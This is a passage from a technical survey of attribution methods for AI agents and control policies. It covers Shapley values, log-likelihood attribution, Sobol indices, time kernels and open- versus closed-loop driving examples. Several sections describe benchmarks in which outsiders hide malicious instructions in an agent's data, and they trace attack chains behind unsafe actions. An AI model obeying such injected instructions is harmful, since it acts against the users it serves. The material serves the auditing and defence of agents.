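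Liao and colleagues therefore scored all 256 subsets of the eight pieces of evidence in each of their 450 tasks. They scored the choice of tool and two of its arguments separately, because evidence that is allowed to determine one may not be allowed to determine another. They used log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), instead of log p. If a token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its log-likelihood grows by only 0.10, but its log-odds grow by 2.40. Log-odds therefore give more credit than log-likelihood does to evidence that arrives when the model is already fairly confident.

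Scoring every subset is feasible only for short histories. Averaging over all orderings also creates unnatural histories, such as ones that contain the agent's comments on a search result but not the result itself. Qian and colleagues defend the chronological order by arguing that an attribution should respect the sequence of tool calls, memory updates and reasoning steps.

### A benchmark of long trajectories

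*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests temporal gain and removal on a much larger scale. Its benchmark contains 1,351 trajectories from three existing collections: AgentDojo, in which outsiders hide malicious instructions in an agent's data, and two parts of Agent3Sigma, another set of security tests. The agent carries out its intended task in 409 trajectories, does something unsafe in 532, and refuses to do so in 410. The longest trajectory has 97 components.

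Chen and colleagues first converted all trajectories to a common format in which a tool call and its result form one component. For each trajectory, a language model then helped identify the action to explain and its "primary" cause, a single earlier component. For some unsafe actions, the annotation also includes an attack chain, through which the harmful influence spread, and an execution chain of the steps that carried out the action. A program checked that causes came before effects, a language model reviewed the content, and people verified the annotations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories allow other plausible explanations.

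The table shows how often each method ranked the primary cause first.

| | Temporal gain | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended actions | 0.621 | 0.372 |
| Unsafe actions | 0.341 | 0.541 |
| Refusals | 0.154 | 0.697 |
| All | 0.369 | 0.537 |

Temporal gain does surprisingly badly on refusals, even when the cause comes immediately before the refusal. It ranks the cause first in 18 per cent of these cases, compared with 95 per cent for removal. Yet both methods score the last component before an action by the difference between the full history and the history without that component. The two scores differ only by a division by the number of tokens, which does not affect the ranking. The poor result must therefore come from earlier components with larger gains. A likely explanation is that the first messages establish what the task is about, which makes almost any later action in that task more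 likely. This would help temporal gain with intended actions, since their cause is often the user's request.

Removal has the opposite weakness when one or more components separate an intended action from its cause. In these cases it ranks the cause first only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for temporal gain. One plausible reason is that agents often restate the user's request in their own plans, so the action remains likely if an analyst deletes the request but keeps those plans. This attribution is open-loop because it keeps plans that the agent would probably not have written without the request.

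The results for chains fit this explanation. The three components that removal ranks highest include between 64 and 90 per cent of the execution chain, depending on the collection, but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack chain. Removal is better at finding the steps the action directly depends on than the events that led to those steps. The execution results do not clearly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that chains are consistently harder to find than primary causes, and the two tasks use different measures.

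### An attribution for each question

Naming one primary cause is difficult when an action involves several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. The paper argues that an auditor should state which part of the action needs explaining. Its method then returns the source of that part and the later steps that passed the information on.

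The benchmark A³Bench has 1,396 questions of four types, about which policy justified an action, where an argument came from, how an earlier failure affected a later step, or what led to unsafe behaviour. A language model proposed the answers and people checked them. For 17.6 per cent of the sources, at least one reviewer flagged that another source was also plausible. The reviewers then agreed on a single answer. Stating the question therefore reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it.

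Log-likelihood already allows some of this separation. The log-likelihood of a tool call is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its parts, so an analyst can attribute the reservation number separately from the tool's name. But this does not separate the effect of the policy behind a cancellation from the effect of the customer's confirmation, since both affect the same tokens.

Liu and colleagues instead compare the actual action with an alternative. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative might be to proceed without committing to that number. They present the two actions to a small language model as options A and B, measure how strongly it prefers the actual one, then swap the labels and average the two results. The gradient of this preference shows which parts of the history influence it most, and they give extra weight to words similar in meaning to the question. This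 method requires two forward passes and one backward pass, while removal needs about 41 forward passes on average.

They tested the method with three small models on 1,041 questions about agents running on GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first.

| | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal gain | 0.259 | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Removal | 0.452 | 0.325 | 0.343 |
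| ContextCite | 0.424 | 0.376 | 0.369 |
| Question-based method | 0.378 | 0.573 | 0.535 |

The comparison favours the new method, because the others did not receive the question and so had to return the same ranking for every question about an action. Even so, the new method comes third with Qwen3.5-2B, although it places the source in the top three more often than the others. With Granite, temporal gain almost never ranks the source first but places it in the top three 42 per cent of the time. This suggests that some other component nearly always comes first, as in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues.

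A further test shows that the question affects how sources are ranked. When Liu and colleagues kept the action the same but replaced the original question with one of a different type, the original source's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) fell from 0.671 to 0.355.

A system combining the three small models found the correct source for 64.5 per cent of questions, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model that read the whole trajectory. The combined system was much better at finding the relevant policy (86 against 54 per cent) but much worse at finding where an argument came from (37 against 68 per cent). In one case, an agent took a ZIP code from a customer's order history and used it in several updates. The system picked a later use instead of the tool result where the code first appeared. Gradients and word similarity indicate that a passage is relevant,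 but not that it was the first to contain the information.

### Histories at which the agent would never have acted

Temporal gain depends on the likelihood of the final action even at points where the agent would never have taken it. An airline agent that had read only its instructions would not cancel a particular reservation, because it would not know it existed. The model still assigns this action a tiny probability, and differences between tiny probabilities can produce large gains. If the log-likelihood rises from −40 to −30, the gain is 10, but the probability remains below one in a trillion. If it rises from −3 to −0.1, the gain is only 2.9, but the probability rises from about 5 to 90 per cent. An analyst who wants to know when the agent decided to act would care more about the smaller gain.

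The larger gain can still be informative. A model can hardly predict a long reservation number, so the component that first mentions it should produce a large gain even if the agent is not close to cancelling anything. Temporal gain therefore seems better for tracing specific details than for locating a decision. The sufficiency test departs even further from normal use, because the model receives a single sentence without its instructions or the rest of the conversation.

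Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removing steps because it puts the agent in situations unlike those it normally meets. Mahale prefers to draw a new action for a step from the unchanged policy and let the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this method to compare the outcomes of the reruns with the original outcome. The method therefore explains an outcome rather than the likelihood of an action. It also fails for a step at which the agent always does the same thing. As Mahale points out, every new draw then returns the original action, so the method assigns the step an effect of exactly zero, however decisive it was.

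Likelihood also depends on the exact wording of an action. Two tool calls that list the same arguments in a different order do the same thing, but they are different strings. Removing an earlier tool call could make the agent switch to the other order, which would lower the likelihood of the recorded string without changing the agent's decision. For short answers, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) handles this by summing the probabilities of all variants of an answer before taking the logarithm. Long messages have too many equivalent versions to sum over.

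Likelihood also does not show whether an input helped the agent act correctly. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scores the tools behind a numerical answer by removing them. Without the document-retrieval tool, the mean log-likelihood per token falls from −0.13 to −2.69, which is equivalent to the typical token's probability falling from 0.88 to 0.07. A web-search tool has a score of only 0.20. The scores measure support for the answer the model gave, so a document that misled the agent would also score highly. They are therefore useful for explaining mistakes, but they cannot show which tools are worth keeping.

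### Models that do not reveal their likelihoods

Many agents run on closed models, which users can reach only through a company's interface. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no current closed model that provides probabilities for tokens chosen by the user. Some interfaces return probabilities for the tokens the model generates, or for the few most likely tokens at each position. These are not enough for attribution, because the recorded action may no longer be among the likely ones when part of the history is missing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message for GPT-5 models stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities.

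An analyst could instead sample many responses and count how often the action occurs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates the probabilities of single tokens this way, with up to 16 samples for each. Whole actions can require many more samples, since an action with a log-likelihood of −6 occurs only about once in 400. The analyst would also need a separate set of samples for every history.

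Patel and colleagues avoid likelihoods by having a language model judge how well each source supports each key point of an answer. To value a set of sources, they take the best support that any source in the set gives each key point and compute a weighted sum over the key points. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for this sum, and two equally good sources split the credit. But these Shapley values measure how well a source supports the text of the answer, and a model can write an answer that a source supports without having used that source.

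Liu and colleagues use a small open model in place of the closed one, which raises a similar question. They found that models which reproduced the original agent's actions more often did not always give better attributions. Two Granite models, for instance, reproduced those actions less often than the agent's own model did but ranked sources better. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a substitute need not imitate the agent. It also suggests that a method can score well on the benchmark by finding the evidence a careful reader would connect with the action. They accept this limit because they aim to trace the visible history, not the agent's internal computation.

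### Densities for continuous actions

For continuous actions, the counterpart of a token's probability is the density of the policy's distribution at the action taken. Unlike a probability, a density depends on the unit in which the action is measured. But switching from degrees to radians only adds a constant to every log density, which cancels when one compares the action's log densities given two different histories or images.

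Suppose a policy draws its steering angle from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of one degree. The mean is 2 degrees if the lane marking is visible and 4 degrees if it is not. For an angle a, the marking changes the log density by

½[(a − 4)² − (a − 2)²].

If the policy draws its mean action of 2 degrees, the marking's contribution is 2. If it draws 3 degrees, the contribution is zero, because this angle is equally likely with and without the marking. If it draws 3.5 degrees, the contribution is −1, because the marking made this angle less likely. The squared change in the mean is the same in all three cases. Attributing the likelihood therefore explains the action that the policy drew, and averaging the contribution over many draws gives the KL divergence.

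Explaining the likelihood also works for the car that steers 10 degrees left or right of an obstacle at random. Attributing the mean action gave the obstacle no credit, because the mean is zero with or without it. But if the policy steers straight ahead on a clear road, with a standard deviation of one degree around each of the three angles, the obstacle raises the log density of steering 10 degrees left by about 49.

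A deterministic policy has no density over actions. If removing an input changes the steering angle even slightly, the log-likelihood of the original angle falls from zero to minus infinity. A shadow that shifts the angle by a hundredth of a degree would then count as much as a lane marking that shifts it by ten degrees. A language model that always picks the most likely token does not have this problem, because it still computes probabilities for all the other tokens. For a deterministic steering policy, the analyst could assume Gaussian noise of fixed variance on the output, but the drop in log-likelihood would then only be the squared change in the action multiplied by a constant.

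## Which quantity should summarise a trajectory

Ranking inputs by their influence on a whole plan usually means reducing the plan to one number, using a rule called an output functional. One example is the log-likelihood of an action. Simpler examples are the last action, the sum of the actions, and the action with the largest magnitude.

Several of these quantities have a physical meaning for a car. At constant speed and small angles, the sum of the steering angles is proportional to the change in the car's heading. The sideways displacement gives early actions more weight, because the car spends longer travelling in the new direction. With three steps of equal length, the weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. The table shows how each quantity's variance divides in the toy policy.

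| Output functional | In terms of the inputs | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Sum of actions | 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 9/17 | 4/17 | 4/17 |
| Sideways displacement | 13x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 169/189 | 16/189 | 4/189 |
| Largest absolute action | 5/2 + x₁/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared actions | 11 + 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 |

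On its own, x₁ explains none of the variance of the last action but all of the variance of the largest one. The largest action is 3 when x₁ = +1 and 2 when x₁ = −1, whatever the value of x₂. All five rows are correct. An engineer who worries about overloading the steering motor needs the largest action, while one who worries about the kerb needs the displacement.

Gamboa and colleagues give an example in which a point lies at a random distance from the origin, in a random direction within a quarter circle. The direction alone explains about 36 per cent of the variance of each coordinate, but it has no effect on the squared distance. An attribution of squared action size can therefore miss an input that determines only the direction in which a robot's hand moves.

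The choice of quantity can also reverse a comparison between attribution methods. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, hiding the patches that attention weights ranked highest changed the predicted actions slightly more than hiding those that the gradient method ranked highest. But when the robot acted on the masked images, hiding the gradient method's top 10 per cent of patches cut the success rate to 18.8 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for the better attention ranking and 65.8 per cent for random patches. Part of the gradient method's advantage may come from tuning, since Agrawal and colleagues chose their own method's settings by success rate and left the attention method at its published settings. In their other test environment, hiding the top 10 per cent ranked by attention lowered the success rate more.

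For the largest action, as for collisions, the Shapley values depend on whether one averages over the missing inputs before or after computing the summary. The plan (2, 0, −3) has a largest action of 3, and the average largest action over all four plans is 2.5. The Shapley values of this difference are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If one instead averages the plans first and takes the largest action of the average plan, which is (0, 0, 0) when no input is known, the values are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. For the sum of the actions, or any other weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

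### When contributions cancel

Adding up an input's scores over time can hide its influence. In the plan (2, 0, −3), the Shapley values for the three actions are 2, 1 and −1 for x₁, and 0, −1 and −2 for x₂.

| | Sum of scores | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 |
| x₂ | −3 | 3 |

The input x₂ has more influence when measured by the size of its signed sum, but x₁ has more when measured by the absolute scores. The signed sums add up to −1, which is the sum of the plan's actions, so they are the right choice for explaining the car's heading. The absolute scores measure how strongly each input affected the actions, even if the effects later cancelled.

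However, the absolute scores add up to 7, which is not a property of the plan. The total amount of steering, regardless of direction, is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. This is also the average over all plans, so attributing this total directly gives 0.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. Adding up absolute scores is therefore different from explaining the total amount of steering.

Sensitivity analysts face the same problem with the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many starting points and originally averaged the resulting changes in the output. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that this average can mislead when the changes have different signs, so Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging their absolute values. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), analysts still calculate the standard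 deviation of the signed changes. A large value points to interactions or a nonlinear effect.

Reporting both kinds of total makes sense for policies as well. If an input has a large absolute total and a small signed one, it pushed the actions in both directions. In their Atari study, Qian and colleagues ranked features by mean absolute Shapley values, which cannot show whether a feature had opposing effects.

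### A framework for outputs that change over time

Analysts can also take neighbouring moments into account when explaining one moment. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that applies to any model whose output is a curve, such as a forecast of a patient's blood lactate over 24 hours. The title refers to Hilbert spaces, in which mathematicians can treat whole curves like vectors.

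The analyst first removes inputs, usually by averaging over their possible values, which gives a curve for every subset S of known inputs. The next choice is what to explain about these curves. It can be the prediction in a single case, the covariance between moments over many cases, or the expected error. A kernel K(t, s) then determines how much the value at moment s counts towards the explanation of moment t. For a prediction,

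v(S, t) = ∫ K(t, s) v₀(S, s) ds,

where v₀ is the value before the kernel is applied. The analyst can examine v at each moment or integrate it over time to get one number.

Finally, the analyst decides whether an input's score should leave out interactions, include a share of them, as the Shapley value does, or include them in full. For the third action of the plan (2, 0, −3), these options give x₁ a score of 0, −1 or −2, respectively.

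The kernel is the new element. An identity kernel keeps every moment separate, as most existing methods do. A smoothing kernel such as exp(−|t − s|/ℓ) spreads each effect over nearby moments, with ℓ setting how far. A correlation kernel gives more weight to moments whose outputs tend to rise and fall together. A causal kernel spreads effects only forward in time. The table applies all four to the Shapley values of the plan (2, 0, −3). In the table, the smoothing and causal kernels halve the weight with each step of distance.

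| Kernel | x₁ at steps 1, 2, 3 | x₂ at steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2, 1, −1 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Smoothing | 2.25, 1.5, 0 | −1, −2, −2.5 |
| Correlation | 2.71, 2.10, −0.68 | −0.71, −1.63, −2.32 |
| Causal | 2, 2, 0 | 0, −1, −2.5 |

The smoothing kernel gives x₂ a score of −1 for the first action, although that action is 2x₁ and does not depend on x₂. A symmetric kernel gives time s the same weight in explaining time t as it gives t in explaining s, so it spreads effects backward as much as forward. In an example by Langbein and colleagues, a price shock begins after half an hour, but a symmetric kernel attributes earlier prices to it. Similarly, a car's speed at second nine could be attributed to a pedestrian who steps into the road at second ten. The correlation kernel has the same problem, since the first two actions have a correlation of 0.71.

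The causal kernel avoids this by giving later moments no weight. Strictly speaking, it falls outside the framework, because Langbein and colleagues define kernels as symmetric.

They recommend choosing the kernel to fit the question instead of tuning it. The identity kernel shows which input affects the action at a given moment, while smoothing suits noisy outputs and influences that should count for longer. But smoothing reveals nothing new about the policy, because its scores are weighted sums of the original ones.

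One kernel may not suit every input. In a simulated three-day drug response, a kernel with a daily cycle suits a dose taken every morning, but it makes a one-off event seem to recur. Langbein and colleagues therefore suggest allowing each input its own kernel, but the Shapley values then no longer add up to a single smoothed version of the output.

### When the kernel changes the ranking

Integrating over time simplifies the role of the kernel. For predictions, the total becomes

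∫ w(s) v₀(S, s) ds, with w(s) = ∫ K(t, s) dt,

so the kernel only gives each moment a weight. Theorem 1 of Langbein and colleagues follows from this. If one input has at least as high a score as another at every moment, it also has at least as high a total under any kernel without negative weights. For Shapley values, the condition is that knowing the first input gives at least as high a value as knowing the second, at every moment and for every set of other known inputs.

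The toy policy meets this condition, and x₁ has a higher total than x₂ under the identity kernel (2 against −3), the smoothing kernel (3.75 against −5.5) and the causal kernel (4 against −3.5). But the theorem compares signed scores, and analysts usually rank inputs by the size of their influence. By size, x₂ comes first under the identity and smoothing kernels, and x₁ under the causal kernel. Langbein and colleagues rank inputs by the integral of absolute effects in some experiments. The theorem does not cover that ranking or correlation kernels with negative entries.

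The guarantee fails for variance because the kernel can then include covariances between time steps. Suppose input A turns the steering by 1 degree in the same direction at two successive steps, while input B turns it by 2 degrees one way and then 2 degrees the other way. Each input's initial direction is random. The variance at each step is 1 for A and 4 for B, so the identity kernel gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 8. A constant kernel, with K = 1 everywhere, also adds the covariances, which raises A's total to 4 and lowers B's to 0.

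Theorem 2 explains this result. With a constant kernel, the total is

∫∫ Cov(F(t), F(s)) dt ds = Var(∫ F(t) dt),

where F is the output curve given the known inputs. The resulting index is therefore the ordinary Sobol index of the time integral. For the toy policy, the integral corresponds to the sum of the actions, so the shares are 9/17, 4/17 and 4/17.

Langbein and colleagues wrongly equate this constant-kernel index with the indices of Gamboa and colleagues and Alexanderian and colleagues. Both groups add up only the variances at each moment, which corresponds to the identity kernel and gives 5/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Alexanderian and colleagues mention the time integral separately, as one of the single numbers that earlier studies used.

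The difference between the two indices matters for steering. A car changing lanes steers one way and then back by about the same amount. If the two amounts are always equal, the integral is always zero and its Sobol index is undefined, even though the inputs may determine when and how sharply the car changes lanes.

### A trading day and a Beige Book

Langbein and colleagues tested the framework on stock-market volatility. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on data from a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The forest uses six facts known before the market opens to predict how much the size of the fund's price movements will deviate from the usual daily pattern in each of 78 five-minute intervals.

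They examined 13 July 2022, when the Federal Reserve published its Beige Book, a report on the state of the economy, at 14:00. The largest contribution came from the previous day's VIX, an index of expected volatility. With the identity kernel, the VIX's effect over the day was too noisy to interpret. A smoothing kernel with a scale of 40 minutes showed a U-shaped effect, larger near the market's opening and closing.

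Another input indicates whether the day has a scheduled economic announcement. With a causal kernel, its effect jumped at 14:00 and then faded. Its total effect was 1.61 times as large when it included a share of the interactions. Before 14:00 the announcement and the VIX were slightly redundant, and afterwards they reinforced each other. A single number for the whole day would have hidden this change.

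Langbein and colleagues attribute the jump to the Beige Book, but their announcement input marks only days with a Federal Reserve interest-rate meeting, inflation figures or employment figures, not Beige Book releases. The US government published inflation figures on 13 July 2022, but at 8:30, before trading began. The jump more likely comes from interest-rate decisions, which the Federal Reserve announces at 14:00. The forest cannot distinguish the types of announcement, so it may have learned the jump from those days and applied it to the other announcement days. In that case the attribution describes the model correctly, but the economic interpretation is wrong.

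The interaction is also uncertain. The forest had 448 days of training data and explained only 12 per cent of the variance on new days. In a test with simulated data, where the true effects were known, a random forest with 500 training examples estimated an interaction with an average error of 39 per cent. That interaction was deliberately weak, but the data were less noisy than stock prices.

### Electricity demand

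Another study used the framework to explain the variance of predicted electricity demand for two datasets. One contains hourly consumption for a single French household over about 1,400 days, and the other contains half-hourly demand for Great Britain over about 1,800 days. The previous day's average consumption mattered most for the household, while the month and season mattered most for Great Britain.

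With the identity kernel, the household's inputs had their largest effects during the morning and evening peaks. A correlation kernel merged these peaks into a broad rise. For national demand, the correlation kernel made the effects almost constant throughout the day. Langbein and colleagues conclude that household suppliers should plan reserves for the peak hours, while the national grid should plan capacity for whole days.

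The second recommendation does not follow from the attribution alone. National demand is strongly correlated across the day, so the correlation kernel gives nearly equal weight to every half-hour. Langbein and colleagues scale the weights so that the value at each moment is a weighted average of the effects over the day. With nearly equal weights, this average is nearly the same at every moment, so an input that affected demand for only one hour would appear to act all day. The flat curves therefore mainly reflect the correlation of demand, and the identity kernel is more useful for seeing when an input matters.

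The ranking also has a problem because the standard interpretation of Sobol indices requires independent inputs, and the analysts calculated the season from the month, so these two inputs are far from independent.

### Metres, radians and gripper commands

Another problem is that the components of a robot action have different units. A typical action in *AVA-VLA* (2025) has seven components: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper. Larger robots need more components. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a full action has 26 numbers for each of two arms and 8 for the body, and the policy predicts 30 actions at a time, so each prediction contains 1,800 numbers.

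Many attribution scores add up squared changes over all components, so the result depends on the units. Suppose that hiding an object shifts the commanded position of the hand by 2 centimetres, turns the wrist by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and changes the gripper command from 0 to 1. The components then contribute the following shares of the total squared change:

| Units | Position | Rotation | Gripper |
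|---|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.04% | 8% | 92% |
| Centimetres and radians | 79% | 2% | 20% |
| Centimetres and degrees | 1% | 98% | 0.3% |

Each choice of units makes a different component dominate, although the robot's behaviour is the same. Sobol indices that add up variances across components have the same problem. Gamboa and colleagues consider an output with two components, aX₁ and X₂, where both inputs have the same variance. The share of X₁ is a²/(a² + 1). (Their paper prints the numerator as a, but then the shares would not add up to one.) With a = 1, each input accounts for half the total variance. Converting the first component from metres to centimetres makes a = 100, and X₁ accounts for 99.99 per cent.

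In an earlier note, *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (2013), Gamboa, Janon and colleagues proved that rescaling the outputs has the same effect as changing their weights in the index, so choosing units also means choosing weights. They argued for equal weights on the grounds that rotating the outputs should not affect the result. That argument does not apply here because rotating metres into gripper commands has no meaning.

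One alternative is to project the action onto a fixed direction. *STAR* (2026) uses the direction of the robot's current action u and computes the gradient of the projection. For a single action, this equals the gradient of the squared length |u|², divided by 2|u|. Both scores therefore rank pixels in the same order and depend on the units in the same way. They also ignore changes at right angles to the current action. If a robot's hand is moving straight ahead, an object that would pull it sideways gets a score of zero.

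### Range, variance or effect on the task

Dividing each component by its range removes the units, but one extreme value in the data can widen the range and shrink all other scores for that component. A gripper that is either open or closed moves through its whole range whenever it changes, so each change counts as much as the arm's longest possible movement.

Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to extreme values. Each component then has a variance of one, and the aggregated Sobol index becomes a plain average of the components' separate indices. Alexanderian and colleagues' objection to separate indices for each point in time applies here too, because a component that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies widely. Rare commands can also dominate scores for single decisions. If a gripper is closed in only 1 per cent of the recorded steps, its standard deviation is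 about 0.1, so closing it is a change of ten standard deviations, or 100 when squared.

Scaling by the effect on the task is better, if one can measure it. Suppose a grasp fails when the position is wrong by 1 centimetre, the rotation by 0.5 radians or the gripper command by 0.5. Dividing the changes in the example by these tolerances gives 2, 0.6 and 2. Position and gripper then each account for 48 per cent of the total squared change and rotation for 4 per cent, and these shares don't depend on the original units.

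The tolerances differ between reaching and grasping, and finding them requires experiments. Kim and Choi's weights for joint torques are a step in this direction, but they measure how far the hand moves, not whether the task succeeds. *From Pixels to Actions* weights groups of components during training, giving the hand's movement and gripper a weight of 2 and the arm joints, finger joints and body a weight of 1 each. An analyst could reuse these weights, but they balance the training objective and don't measure how much each group matters to the task.

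### Principal components

The patterns of variation found by principal component analysis can also summarise a trajectory. For the toy policy, the strongest pattern gives the three actions weights of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.67, which represents steering in one direction throughout, and accounts for 52 per cent of the summed variance. The next pattern has weights of 0.66, 0.23 and −0.72, which represents steering one way and then back, and accounts for 43 per cent. On its own, x₂ explains 23 per cent of the variance of the first pattern but only 5 per cent of the second. It therefore has more influence on how far the car turns than on whether it turns back.

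Such patterns are easier to interpret than hundreds of separate actions, and they distinguish a steady turn from a lane change. But they depend on the units, because components expressed in larger numbers have larger variances. Dropping the weaker patterns can also discard small movements that the task depends on.

*Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) notes that there is no generally accepted extension of Sobol indices to several outputs. Earlier studies either ignored the covariances between outputs or removed them with principal components. The paper instead analyses the covariances and returns a matrix of indices, which keeps more information but does not produce a single ranking of the inputs.

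### Four replies

Analysts who explain each action separately can put off choosing an output functional, since they can later combine the scores to explain the heading, the displacement or any other weighted sum. They also avoid mixing units, because each component gets its own attribution. But the scores cannot be combined to explain the largest action. Nobody can read 1,800 attributions for every decision either, so analysts still have to select or summarise them.

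Supporters of explaining the variance of the whole trajectory can reply that adding up variances keeps opposite effects from cancelling. This works particularly well when all outputs are of the same kind. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (2026), for example, every output is 1 or 0, depending on whether a location lies inside a region, so analysts don't have to reconcile units. For robot actions, they have to state how they weight the outputs as well as which input distribution they use, since either can change the ranking of the inputs.

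Researchers who explain the consequences of actions would let the environment determine how much each action matters. The weights of 5 : 3 : 1 for sideways displacement come from the car's motion, and a success rate combines metres, radians and gripper commands without a conversion factor. Agrawal and colleagues' results support this view, because the patches that changed the actions most were not always the ones the robot needed to succeed. However, someone still has to choose the functional by defining success or the reward.

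Likelihood puts changes in different action components on a common scale. For a Gaussian policy, the KL divergence divides each component's squared change by twice that component's variance, so the units cancel. A gripper command that the policy outputs as a probability can be measured on the same scale. But the variance measures how much the policy varies a component, not how much the component matters. If human demonstrators always held the wrist at the same angle out of habit, the policy may have a very small standard deviation for that angle, and even a harmless rotation would get a high score.

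Many policies also lack a convenient likelihood. In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined eight models that guide robots using written directions. Depending on the model, they computed gradients of token log-probabilities, of selected parts of the output, or of the inner product between the predicted path and a fixed copy of it. The sizes of such scores are not comparable between models. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their masking tests by comparing, within each model, the effect of hiding a landmark with the effect of hiding a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

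## Whether the environment should respond when an input is changed

Suppose an engineer erases the lane marking from one image of a recorded drive and runs the network again. The new steering command would have moved the car somewhere else, so the next image would have been different too. Open-loop attribution keeps the later images as recorded. In closed-loop attribution, a simulated car carries out the new command and the network receives the resulting images.

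Keeping the recorded states isolates the policy, so two cars with the same network but different tyres get the same open-loop attribution for a recorded image. The method needs no simulator, so it also works for accidents that nobody can repeat. Supporters of closed-loop attribution object that the altered drive could never have happened, because a car that misses a bend is not back in the middle of its lane one frame later. An open-loop result describes how the network responds to a set of images, but not how the marking affected the drive.

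Closed-loop attribution takes more computation. Exact Shapley values for six inputs require 64 runs, which would take more than four hours of simulated driving on the lane-keeping course of Ghalan and colleagues. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that closed-loop results vary a lot between runs, so each run may need repeating. The result also depends on how much of the simulated world can respond. In the current version of *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the network controls its own car, but all other road users follow their recorded paths, so a driver who would have braked for the car keeps going.

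### A car that corrects its own mistakes

A small example shows how far the two answers can differ. Let xₜ be a car's sideways offset from the centre of its lane and aₜ its steering correction. The controller and the car follow

aₜ = −0.5xₜ

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ,

and the car starts at x₀ = 4. The analyst hides the offset at the first step only, so the controller reads it as 0 and does not steer.

| | Actions | Total steering | Final offset |
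|---|---|---|---|
| Offset visible | −2, −1, −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden once, later states as recorded | 0, −1, −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 (recorded) |
| Hidden once, loop runs | 0, −2, −1 | −3 | 1 |

Hiding the offset changes the total steering by 2 in the open loop but by only 0.5 in the closed loop. In the closed loop, the car stays further out, so the controller steers harder afterwards and makes up 1.5 of the missing 2. Each further step halves the remaining difference, which is about 0.004 after ten steps, so the first reading gets almost no credit for the total steering even though the controller used it.

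This depends partly on the choice of output functional. The car's total steering always equals its final offset minus its initial offset, so it is nearly the same for every controller that eventually centres the car. But the sum of the offsets after each step, which measures how far off-centre the car is and for how long, doubles from 3.5 to 7 when the first reading is missing.

Feedback can also enlarge an effect. Suppose the car drifts outward by itself, so that xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + aₜ, and a stronger controller applies aₜ = −1.5xₜ. With the offset visible, this car passes through the same positions as the first one: 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

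| | Actions | Total steering | Final offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset visible | −6, −3, −1.5 | −10.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden once, later states as recorded | 0, −3, −1.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 (recorded) |
| Hidden once, loop runs | 0, −12, −6 | −18 | 2 |

The same masking now leaves the car at an offset of 2 instead of 0.5. The two attributions of the total steering also have opposite signs. Hiding the first reading reduces the amount of steering by 6 in the open loop but increases it by 7.5 in the closed loop, because there the car drifts to 8 before the controller reacts.

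### What an analyst can set freely

In a closed loop, earlier actions help determine later observations, so an analyst can't set them freely. The analyst can freely set only what comes from outside the loop, namely the initial conditions, the instructions, disturbances such as a gust of wind, and sensor errors.

Hiding the offset is a sensor error, since the car is still at 4 while the controller reads 0. Starting the car at 0 changes the initial conditions. The first car then needs no steering, so the total changes by 3.5. The "effect of the initial offset" on total steering is therefore 2, 0.5 or 3.5, depending on whether one hides the offset in an open loop, hides it in a closed loop or removes it by starting the car at 0. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the ability to set the starting state to identify observations that mislead an imitating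 policy.

Sensor errors are convenient for Sobol indices because they can be independent of one another. If the first car's three readings have independent errors with equal variance, each error explains a third of the variance of the total steering in the open loop. In the closed loop, the shares are 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, because the controller has had time to correct most of the effect of the earlier errors.

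### Small changes over long runs

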